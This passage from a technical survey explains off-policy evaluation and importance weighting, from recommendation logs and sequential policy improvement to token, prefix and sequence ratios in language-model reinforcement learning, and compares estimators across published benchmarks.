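A recommendation system may choose among a million items. If the logging policy chose uniformly, evaluating a policy that always recommends one item gives an importance weight of a million to the rare records with that item and zero to the rest.

One way to reduce the variance is to weight by something coarser than the action. Bottou and colleagues used the fact that users see the advertisements on a page but not the scores behind them. Many different scores lead to the same set of advertisements, so the weight for clicks can be the ratio of that set's probability under the new policy to its probability under the logging policy, with each probability summed over all the scores that produce the set. This narrowed the inner interval considerably on the same data.

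Saito and Joachims generalised the idea in 2022 to any features of an action. Suppose a service recommended films uniformly at random from a catalogue of 1,000, with 100 in each of ten genres, and logged the results. To evaluate a policy that always recommends one film, importance sampling gives records of that film a weight of 1,000. Weighting by genre gives records of every film in its genre a weight of 10, and so uses about 100 times as many records. The estimate is unbiased if a film affects the reward only through its genre. If films in the genre earn 0.2 on average and the recommended one earns 0.3, the estimate converges to 0.2 instead of 0.3. The estimate also cannot distinguish between films of the same genre, which is a further problem for learning.

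Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, argues that with many actions the main obstacle is optimising the estimate, rather than making it accurate. For example, suppose a policy chooses action A, which earns 0.5, with probability 0.999, and action B, which earns 1, with probability 0.001. The usual parameters are scores whose exponentials are proportional to the action probabilities. Raising B's score increases the policy's value at a rate of only 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005, so gradient ascent improves the policy very slowly, even if the estimate is perfect.

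Aouali recommends replacing the probability π(a | s) in the objective with its logarithm. In the example, the weighted log-likelihood rises at a rate of about 1 as B's score increases, about 2,000 times faster than the original objective. For policies with linear scores, every local maximum of the new objective is also a global maximum. However, the policy that maximizes it may not have the highest value. With one state and exact weights, the objective is highest when each action's probability is proportional to its reward, so B gets a probability of two thirds and the policy's value is 0.83 instead of 1. In this case, always taking the policy's most likely action recovers the best choice.

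In Aouali's experiments, on data sets with up to a million actions, objectives of this kind consistently beat more sophisticated estimators. The last row of the CIFAR-100 results is consistent with this. Aouali also proposes a direct method in which actions share hidden factors, so that data on one item inform estimates for similar ones. This method does not require the logging policy to have tried every action.

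### Improving a policy over many decisions

For sequential problems, the weights apply to whole trajectories, so a tight lower confidence bound requires far more data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, split the logged data in two. They use one part to pick a single candidate policy and the other to test whether a lower bound on its value exceeds a required level. If the test fails, the algorithm returns no new policy. Because the test data did not influence the choice of candidate, the bound needs no correction for the search.

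In the ten-step example, ordinary importance sampling needs about 560 trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the 80/20 policy beats the 50/50 policy's value of 5. This assumes the estimate is normally distributed, which it is not at that sample size. Hoeffding's inequality gives a strict guarantee without assuming normality, but it uses only the range of the weighted returns, from 0 to 1,100, and requires about 200,000 trajectories.

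Capping the weighted returns greatly reduces the number of trajectories needed. Because returns in the example are never negative, a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the value. A cap of 247, the weighted return of a trajectory that takes the first action nine times, lowers the average from 8 to 7.17 and the requirement to about 19,500 trajectories. The analyst must choose the cap without looking at the test data. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same three researchers, had already used caps in this way.

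Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, put a lower bound directly into the objective. They subtract a penalty proportional to

largest return × √(second moment of the trajectory weight / n).

The variance of the estimate is at most the square of this quantity. The algorithm collects trajectories, improves the policy on them until the penalty outweighs the gains, and then collects more with the new policy.

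In the ten-step example, let the candidates be policies that take the first action with a constant probability p. With 1,000 trajectories from the 50/50 policy and a penalty of exactly this size, the true value minus the penalty is highest at p ≈ 0.78. Adding 1,000 trajectories from the p ≈ 0.78 policy raises the best p to about 0.99. Without this second batch, the penalty at p = 0.99 would be about 9, which cancels almost all of the value.

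### Reusing old trajectories

Policy-gradient methods normally estimate the gradient of the value from a fresh batch of trajectories, take one step and throw the batch away. Variance-reduced versions keep the previous gradient estimate as a control variate. They compute the gradient at both the new and the old parameters on the same fresh trajectories, and add the difference to the previous estimate. The two gradients share most of their noise, so their difference is much less noisy than either one. The fresh trajectories come from the new policy, so the gradient at the old parameters needs importance weights, which stay close to 1 if the steps are small.

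*Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* analyses two variance-reduced policy gradient methods. STORM-PG mixes some of the old gradient estimate into every update, and PAGE-PG occasionally recomputes its estimate from a large batch. Earlier proofs for these kinds of methods assumed that the variance of the importance weights was bounded. The paper avoids that assumption by using defensive importance sampling.

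With this change, the number of trajectories needed to get within ε of the best value grows like 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε³ in earlier results for plain policy gradients and several variance-reduced methods. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on 1/ε² in the worst case. The upper bound assumes that any policy where the gradient of the value is small is already close to the best one, which rules out poor local peaks. In the paper's experiments, the defensive version of STORM-PG learned from the fewest trajectories.

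## Importance weights in training language models

A language model writes an answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon is the length of the answer, which can be thousands of tokens. In mathematics, a checker usually gives the finished answer a single reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

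Generating answers is slow, so developers sample a large batch and make several updates from it. Many systems also generate answers on one set of machines while updating the model on another. Either way, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model, which acts as the behaviour policy. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026), for example, reports training on answers from a version 32 to 47 updates behind the current one.

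Small differences between the policies at each token can give the trajectory weight a very high variance. If the second moment of each token's ratio is 1.001, a typical ratio is within about 3% of 1. Over 4,000 tokens, the second moment of the product is 1.001⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 54, so 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of about 18. If the second moment per token is 1.01, the product's is about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is too large for any practical batch.

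### A gradient instead of a value

Off-policy evaluation wants the value of π, while training wants the direction in which to change π. The policy gradient is

∇V(π) = Σₜ E_π(A(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)),

where the *advantage* A is how much better the chosen token is than the model's average choice at that point. The term for token t depends only on the text up to and including that token. Its correct weight is therefore the *prefix ratio*, Wₜ = ρ₁ × … × ρₜ, and the later ratios drop out as they do in per-decision importance sampling. The *token ratio* is ρₜ alone, and the *whole-answer ratio* is the full product W.

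Marginalised weighting does not reduce the variance here, because only one path leads to a given text. Siboni (2026) proves in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* that in such problems the visitation ratio equals the product of the earlier ratios on every trajectory, so it has the same variance.

In other respects, training tolerates error better than evaluation does. A gradient of the wrong size but the right direction still improves the model, and the next batch of answers can correct an error. The developer also chooses how far π moves before sampling again. At the moment of sampling every ratio is 1, and *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the gradient of the token-ratio objective is then exactly right, so the dispute is about updates made after π has moved.

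### PPO and GRPO: the token ratio

PPO and its variant GRPO weight each token by ρₜ. PPO estimates the advantage with a second network. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same question and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

Both methods clip the ratios to discourage large changes to any one token's probability, a different purpose from clipping in off-policy evaluation. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping does not limit the change in the probability of the whole text, since 4,000 ratios of 1.01 all pass unclipped and multiply to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

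The bias comes from omitting the ratios of the preceding text. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains that the token ratio corrects the choice of token at each stored text, but those texts still appear as often as the old model wrote them. The paper keeps the token ratio anyway and bounds the error in the estimated value by A_max × T² × κ, where A_max is the largest advantage, T is the length and κ is the average over positions of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence at each. A second moment of 1.001 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.0005, so at 4,000 tokens the bound is 8,000 × A_max, which is too large to guarantee anything for a reward between 0 and 1.

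*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) defends the token ratio as a first-order approximation. If each token's ratio is 1 + δₜ, with δₜ small, the whole-answer ratio is roughly 1 + Σδₜ when products such as δ₁ × δ₂ are negligible. They are negligible for short answers or very small updates. But for 4,000 independent tokens whose per-token ratios have a second moment of 1.001, Σδₜ has a standard deviation of 2, and the neglected products are not small.

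### GSPO: a normalised whole-answer ratio

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, give every token in an answer the same weight, W^(1/T), the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios. They argue that a token ratio cannot correct anything because the log contains only one sampled token at each position. That argument is weak because inverse propensity scoring also uses one action per state and averages over records.

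The practical case for GSPO is stronger. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, which routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, about 10% of the activated sub-networks changed after every update, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO converged only with an extra procedure that replays the old routing, which GSPO did not need.

GSPO's weight is almost always close to 1, so it corrects very little for the difference between the policies. Its main effect is to exclude some answers from the update through clipping. Zheng and colleagues clip the weight at 0.9997 and 1.0004, which correspond to whole-answer ratios of about 0.3 and 5 for a 4,000-token answer. A good answer stops contributing above the upper limit, and a bad one stops contributing below the lower limit. The limits are stricter for short answers. For a 1,000-token answer, the upper limit corresponds to a ratio of only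 1.5.

The bias also depends on the baseline, because W^(1/T) does not average 1. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged under the token, prefix and whole-answer ratios, but changes it under GSPO. Subtracting the group's average reward limits this effect.

### TOPR: a truncated whole-answer ratio

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with unweighted training, which keeps lowering the probability of an answer with a negative reward indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The paper's method, TOPR, weights these answers by min(W, 1), so their effect on training fades as the model stops producing them. Answers with positive rewards get a weight of 1, because a weight of W would almost ignore good answers that the model rarely gives, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

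For positive rewards, this amounts to replacing W with 1 + log W, which is never larger than W, so the method maximises a lower bound on the value. The drawback is that TOPR copies good answers in proportion to how often the old model gave them.

In tests on school mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and answers of at most 512 tokens, weighting by the plain whole-answer ratio did as well as TOPR under default settings. Its gradients kept growing, but the default cap on the size of each update limited their effect. With a much looser cap and 60% wrong answers in the data, plain weighting made the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it. Truncating W for all answers reached a slightly higher peak accuracy than TOPR but was less reliable when few answers were correct.

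### The gradient in the ten-step example

The ten-step example can be treated as a ten-token answer in which a single parameter θ sets the probability of the first action, π = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The value is 10π, so the gradient at π = 0.8 is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. We assume every token gets the same advantage, the return minus the logged average of 5. The table leaves out reward noise, PPO-style clipping and division by length.

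| Method | Weight on token t | Average gradient | Variance per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer ratio | W | 1.6 | 1,298 |
| Prefix ratio | Wₜ | 1.6 | 115 |
| Token ratio (PPO, GRPO) | ρₜ | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Normalised ratio (GSPO) | W^(1/10) | 1.29 | 11.9 |
| TOPR | 1 or min(W, 1) | −0.56 | 1.2 |

TOPR's update goes in the wrong direction because the good trajectories in the log, weighted by their advantages, take the first action about 70% of the time, so copying them pulls a policy that takes it 80% of the time back toward 70%. The two policies in this example differ far more than successive versions of a language model do, and TOPR would normally draw new samples long before the policies differed this much.

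The token ratio looks ideal only because no action changes the value of later actions. Suppose a trajectory earns 1 if it takes the first action all ten times and 0 otherwise, like a proof in which every step must be right. The true gradient is 0.215. The token ratio gives 0.003 on average, since the other nine actions still come from the 50/50 policy. The prefix ratio gives 0.057, because it corrects the earlier actions but not the later ones, which also affect the reward. The prefix ratio would give 0.215 only if A were the expected outcome under the new policy instead of a sampled outcome from the old one.

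### Should training restore the prefix ratio?

Four papers in 2026 argued for some form of the prefix ratio. Lei and colleagues derive it as the exact correction but reject the raw product as too noisy. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies the current token's ratio by the smallest ratio earlier in the answer. If that smallest ratio is 0.5 and the current one is 1.1, the weight is 0.55, regardless of the other ratios. This weight no longer estimates the prefix ratio. Instead, it penalizes texts containing a token that is less likely under the new model than under the old one. The smallest ratio can never rise as the answer gets longer, so later tokens tend to get less weight.

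They tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. The figures are average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Answers 0–15 updates old | 32–47 updates old | 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| M2PO (token clipping for stale data) | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

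Stale answers clearly hurt GRPO and GSPO, but M2PO, which ignores the prefix, came within 1.4 points of MinPRO. With the oldest answers in the table, replacing MinPRO's weight with the raw prefix ratio, which is the exact correction, gave 52.7, lower than M2PO and every other prefix summary tested.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full product of token ratios and changes the clipping. The logarithm of the prefix ratio is a sum of token terms, so its standard deviation grows like √t, where t is the token's position. The paper's method, CTPO, widens the clipping range at the same rate on a log scale, from 0.975 to 1.05 at the first token to about 0.2 to 24 at the 4,000th. With a fixed range of 0.5 to 5, up to 20% of late tokens fell outside the range, compared with almost no early ones.

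On four competition benchmarks, CTPO averaged 51.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 47.7 for GSPO and 43.2 for GRPO. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 58.8, 55.5 and 54.6. The larger model scored 55.7 with the prefix ratio and a fixed clipping range, so most of its gain over GSPO came from the clipping schedule. The proof that the prefix ratio is unbiased assumes the true advantage of each token, but the experiments give every token the sampled outcome of the whole answer. As in the all-or-nothing example, each token's ratio then leaves the tokens after it uncorrected.

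*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prefix ratio r mainly to decide when to clip. It starts from an exact identity in which the improvement of π over b equals the sum, over tokens, of the average product of r and the old model's advantage. It sets the clipping range from r − 1 − log r, whose average under the old model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions of text up to that token. However, it weights the gradient at token t by r^(1/t), a geometric mean like GSPO's, so the method no longer follows the identity exactly.

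On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, with three runs per method, EPIC averaged 39.3% across four benchmarks, compared with 34.0% for CTPO, 32.8% for GSPO and 28.7% for GRPO. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that keeps the token ratio, scored 35.5%, more than CTPO. Both Li and colleagues and Lei and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks. This inflates every method's score and makes gaps of a point or two hard to trust.

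Siboni's paper is the most useful of the four for deciding when to use the correction, because it varies the correction's strength. It multiplies the token ratio by (Wₜ₋₁)^α, so α = 0 is PPO and α = 1 is the full prefix ratio. The table below shows the results at the largest gap between policies, on six-token sequences, which are short enough to compute every quantity exactly. The middle column measures the estimate of the improvement, and the last column gives the cosine of the angle between each method's expected gradient and the true one, where 1 is perfect alignment.

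| α | Mean squared error | Alignment with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 0.296 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 2.90 | exact |

So PPO's bias can badly distort the direction, and more data would not fix it. Siboni argues that the correction helps when late tokens still affect the reward and their best choice depends on the earlier text. In a test on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model filling in six-slot records, α = 0.1 beat PPO by 6.7 points early in training, on all 16 random seeds. When the reward depended only on the last slot, the gain was 1.9 points on half the seeds, and full correction did worse than PPO on all ten seeds.

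In scheduling problems of 12 to 50 decisions, applying the correction throughout training had no effect or made results worse. It helped on hard tasks when Siboni used it for only the first few dozen iterations and reused each batch heavily. Siboni concludes that the full correction should not replace PPO, and that the usable α shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. All of these tests are much shorter than a real answer from a language model.

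The theoretical guarantee for the token ratio has the same dependence on length. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) proves that repeated small updates with token ratios approach a comparison policy, but its guarantee includes the constant exp((1 + 1/δ) × V). Here δ, between 0 and 1, sets how the resources needed grow with the required accuracy, and V is the sum of the second moments of the tokens' log-ratios. In the 4,000-token case V is about 4, so with δ = 1 the constant is about 3,000. Keeping the model close to the old one matters more than the choice of ratio. The experiments are consistent with this, since the methods in Lei and colleagues' table were within 1.5 points of each other when the answers were fresh.

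Developers have not settled the question either. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use GRPO, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO.

### Smooth weights and traces

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts the existing corrections by whether they act on tokens or whole answers, where they clip or mask the ratio, and whether they treat good and bad answers alike. Some newer methods change how the weight fades. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIPO*, multiply ρ by

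exp(−½ × (log ρ / σ)²),

so a ratio far from 1 in either direction loses influence gradually. With σ = 0.5, a ratio of 2 gets a weight of 0.77 and a ratio of 0.5 gets 0.19, where PPO's clipping can cut the gradient to zero. A larger σ brings the weight closer to the plain ratio, with less bias and more variance. Lu and colleagues tested this on robot control, including a 7-billion-parameter model that turns images and instructions into movements, so its value for long texts is unknown.

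Eligibility traces address a different weakness, which is that GRPO gives every token equal credit. Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, show that PPO's gradient without clipping is already a trace update. Unlike Retrace, this trace contains no product of ratios, so it spreads credit without correcting for the prefix. They weight the adjustment to earlier tokens by the current token's ratio, so that a token whose own gradient PPO has clipped can still be updated using later tokens. Only the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain receive this extra credit.

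With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved at least once was 1.8 points higher than with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points higher on a 4-billion-parameter one. The gains over an earlier trace method were 2.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. Mou and colleagues bound the difference between their estimator and the ordinary trace, and the bound loosens as the trace gets longer or the two models become more different.

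## How the estimators compare in experiments

Most experiments so far come from papers that introduced an estimator, and the researchers who designed it also chose the test problems. All the estimators look worse in studies that run many of them on the same problems.

### Thirty-three methods in eight environments

*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari racing game Enduro, with horizons of 2 to 1,000 decisions. The researchers ran each target policy 10,000 times to find its true value. They repeated each estimate ten times and divided the mean squared error by the square of the true value to make errors comparable across problems.

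*Fitted Q-evaluation* was the most reliable direct method. It repeats the direct method's regression in rounds, each time using the previous round's Q-function to value the next state. The table shows how often the recommended methods came within 10% of the lowest error.

| Method | Within 10% of the best |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 23.7% |
| Learned visitation ratio (Liu, Tang and colleagues) | 19.0% |
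| MAGIC with Q^π(λ) | 17.3% |
| Q^π(λ) | 15.0% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% |

Even the top-ranked estimator did not meet the criterion in 70% of the conditions. The last row shows the best purely weighted estimator, which Voloshin and colleagues recommend only for short horizons and similar policies.

The difference between the policies affected accuracy at least as much as the horizon did. Voloshin and colleagues measured the mismatch as the largest importance ratio raised to the power of the horizon. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, they increased this number by the same amount either by lengthening the horizon, which made the estimates 10 times less accurate, or by making the policies differ more, which made them 100 times less accurate.

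The ten-step example, whose largest ratio is 1.6, has the same asymmetry. Two different changes each square the mismatch: doubling the horizon to 20, or keeping ten decisions and lowering the behaviour policy's probability of the first action to 0.3125, which raises the largest ratio to 2.56. The second moment of the weight is 469 with the longer horizon and about 1,720 with the larger ratio.

Three other conditions changed the ranking:

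- **Fit of the model.** When the recorded state omitted relevant information, estimators that combine a model with weights clearly beat direct methods. In Enduro, no direct method convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns.
- **Noise in the environment.** With random transitions and little data, direct methods often beat their own doubly robust versions, because the weights magnify the noise. The gap closed as the logs grew.
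- **Knowledge of the behaviour policy.** When the analyst had to estimate the behaviour policy from a small log, simple direct methods could beat every method that used weights.

### Simulated robots

All of these problems had a finite set of actions. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced DOPE, a benchmark that uses simulated robots with continuous actions. It has 10 to 96 target policies per task and logs of 5,000 to 4 million steps. The logs omit the behaviour probabilities, so weighted methods have to estimate them. Besides the absolute error, DOPE measures how well the estimates rank the policies and how much value an analyst would lose by deploying the policy with the highest estimate.

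In one half of DOPE, the logs cover the environment well and the target policies were trained on the same logs. There, fitted Q-evaluation and learned models of the environment beat weighted importance sampling and two learned visitation ratios on all three measures. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as random exploration and human operators, and the target policies were trained separately. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.25 in this half, compared with 0.69 in the first.

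Fitted Q-evaluation still had the lowest absolute error there, but weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the policies better. In mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, no method estimated values well, and only importance sampling had a consistently positive rank correlation. Fitted Q-evaluation greatly overestimated poor policies where it did badly on the first half, which is the worst kind of error for choosing between policies.

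DOPE's design puts the importance-weighted methods at a disadvantage. A deterministic policy over continuous actions has no usable importance ratio, so Fu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to deterministic target policies. If the behaviour policy has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, the second moment of the ratio is about 7.1 for each action dimension. For a robot with six joints to control, the second moment for a single decision is about 127,000. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used more random target policies, and per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were more accurate than in DOPE.

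Learned models of the environment have improved a great deal. Voloshin and colleagues ranked them among the worst direct methods on complex tasks, because small errors in predicting the next state compound over a long trajectory. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that by early 2025 a method of this type led the DOPE benchmark by a significant margin.

### A single decision

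The weighted methods suit recommendation logs, since there is only one decision and software records its probabilities. In *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, Saito, Aihara and colleagues published 26 million recommendations from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website. For seven days in 2019, the site randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies. One chose items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, which favours items that have attracted clicks. An analyst can therefore estimate one policy's click rate from the other's log and check the estimate against the first policy's actual click rate.

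The table shows root mean squared errors, in clicks per 10,000 recommendations, for estimates of the random policy's click rate. The true rates were about 35 for all items and 51 for men's items.

| Estimator | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 | Men's items, 10,000 | Men's items, 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 19.0 | 4.9 | 36.8 | 7.9 |
| Self-normalised | 16.4 | 5.1 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
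| Direct method | 8.0 | 10.3 | 30.4 | 7.7 |
| Doubly robust | 12.0 | 4.8 | 37.5 | 6.1 |
| Doubly robust with optimistic shrinkage | 7.7 | 3.2 | 37.3 | 4.6 |

The direct method was the best or nearly the best with 10,000 records. On the data for all items, its error did not fall with 30 times as many records, so most of that error must have been bias. Shrinkage was the best with 300,000 records. The true rates are also measurements, with 95% margins of 1.0 for all items and 2.1 for men's items, so some of the smaller gaps between estimators mean little.

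*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, whose tests of clipping came up earlier, changes one condition at a time in a simpler problem. The target policy treats a fixed share of people, those with the highest predicted benefit. On data with known effects, the typical relative error was 0.029 for the direct method, 0.030 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.057 for inverse propensity scoring. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* then weakens each ingredient in turn:

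- Replacing the reward model with a crude one on a nonlinear problem raised the direct method's error from 0.036 to 0.099, worse than inverse propensity scoring. The doubly robust error rose only from 0.037 to 0.049. On two other families of problems, the direct method stayed at or near the top.
- Replacing the true logging probabilities with estimated ones raised the share of cases in which inverse propensity scoring was off by more than 10% from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the probability model. The doubly robust error hardly moved.
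- Using a logging policy unrelated to the target policy raised the same failure rate from 8% to 32% when the logging policy was close to deterministic.

The doubly robust estimator was rarely the best here, but it was the only one of the three that did not perform much worse under any of these changes.

### Choosing without knowing the truth

An analyst with a real log cannot look up which estimator has the lowest error. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as circular. Off-policy evaluation is supposed to help choose a learning algorithm's settings, but every evaluation method except importance sampling has settings of its own. Poor settings can be disastrous. In the paper's preliminary tests, fitted Q-evaluation often diverged on policies from one popular training algorithm.

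When transitions are random, squared TD error on held-out data is an unreliable check of a fitted Q-function, because a wrong function can have a lower error than the true one. Suppose the first step earns no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. The true Q-values are 5 for the first step and 10 and 0 for the two states. The TD error at the first step is then always 5 or −5, so the total squared error is 25 per trajectory. A wrong Q-function with values of 5, 7.5 and 2.5 has a TD error of 2.5 in size at each of the two steps, so its total squared error is only 12.5.

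*LSTD-Tournament*, the selector that Liu and colleagues propose, avoids squaring TD errors. It multiplies each candidate's TD errors by the Q-values of every candidate in turn, averages each product over the log, and takes the largest absolute average as the candidate's score. It then selects the candidate with the lowest score. In the example, the true Q-function scores 0 because its TD errors average to zero in every state, while the wrong Q-function scores 12.5 per trajectory.

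*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) instead multiplies by the difference between two candidates and subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of that difference. If one candidate is the truth, the difference equals the other's error. A second version also weights the records by learned visitation ratios. The guarantee then needs weaker assumptions, but the difficulty of estimating the ratios returns.

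The table gives the mean absolute error of the value estimate after selection. The first two columns cover Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with errors in units of return. The third covers 220 combinations of log and target policy from DOPE, with errors as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |
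| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise differences | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Pairwise differences, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |

The new selectors clearly beat the squared TD error, but the DOPE errors are very large. Always guessing the midpoint between the values of the best and worst policies would give an error of at most 0.5. The selectors may not be the cause, since none of them can do better than the best of the 60 fitted Q-functions it chooses from.

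Another approach is to hold out part of the log and compare each estimate with an unbiased importance-weighted estimate from the held-out part. This works for single decisions with moderate ratios. In the ten-step example, however, the ordinary importance sampling estimate from 500 held-out trajectories has a standard error of 1.9, which rises to about 4,600 with 50 decisions.

Combining estimators avoids having to pick one, and the 2019 results for MAGIC suggest this is worthwhile. But MAGIC has to estimate bias without knowing the true value, and automatic tuning has the same weakness. On the fashion data, the tuning procedure of Su and colleagues chose the best shrinkage setting for evaluating the Thompson sampling policy, but for the random policy its choice had an error about 30% higher than the best setting.

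### How far to trust the effective sample size

Effective sample size is an attractive warning sign because it needs no reward model. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, when cases came from different logs and logging policies, it was lower for a failing case of inverse propensity scoring than for a sound one 85% of the time. Analysts usually need to compare target policies on one log, and it was much weaker there, where its correlation with the error had the right sign in only 58% of logs. The threshold that separated safe cases from unsafe ones also did not work on other data.

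The effective sample size can mislead when the logging probabilities are poorly estimated. Suppose an analyst evaluates a deterministic target policy on 1,000 records, and the logging policy took the target's action with probability 0.98 for half the people and 0.02 for the rest. About 500 records match the target, 490 with a weight of 1.02 and 10 with a weight of 50, so the effective sample size is about 39. If the analyst instead assumes a probability of 0.5 for everyone, all 500 records get the same weight and the calculated effective sample size is 500. In the study, when the overall treatment rate replaced the true probabilities, the effective sample size was lower for the failing case only 5% of the time.

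Choosing among policies introduces another source of error. Inverse propensity scoring picked the candidate that was easiest to evaluate up to 2.8 times as often as that candidate was the best, and the direct method sometimes picked it too often as well. With three candidates and one shared log unrelated to any of them, the direct method found the best policy 66% of the time and inverse propensity scoring 61%. With six or seven candidates, these rates fell to 34% and 32%.

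### Simulators and live tests

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on simulators or synthetic logs because, as *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains, ordinary logs lack the outcomes of the actions nobody took. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) finds the true values by running its target policies in the simulated environment. Simulators also usually supply a complete state, unlike hospital records. DOPE makes its tests more realistic by withholding the behaviour probabilities, and Voloshin and colleagues do so by hiding some of the state. They leave to future work the case in which human decision-makers act on information missing from the log.

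Randomised trials supply real outcomes, but the reference values computed from them are noisy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* used three trials. A weighted or doubly robust estimator was the most accurate on all three when the reference value came from the same people as the estimates, but the direct method was the most accurate on all three when the reference came from a separate third of the people. The reference is an importance-weighted average, so on shared data it has some of the same noise as the weighted estimators. A cleaner check used 11,400 pairs of twins, for whom both outcomes are recorded. The model-based estimators beat inverse propensity scoring there too, by a factor of five instead of two.

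Few experiments check estimates against live systems. The fashion data allow such a check, and the Bing experiment of Bottou and colleagues compared predictions with separate traffic. In both cases, the evaluated policies ran at the same time as the logging policy, so neither tests whether an estimate still holds months later.

*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares offline scores with the results of online A/B tests for four deployment decisions. Fitted Q-evaluation, run on data from after the training period, correctly identified the better of the two policies in all four cases, which random guessing would do one time in 16. The results show only whether the method picks the better policy, not whether it estimates the size of the difference accurately. They are also no evidence for importance-weighted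 methods, because fitted Q-evaluation uses no importance weights.
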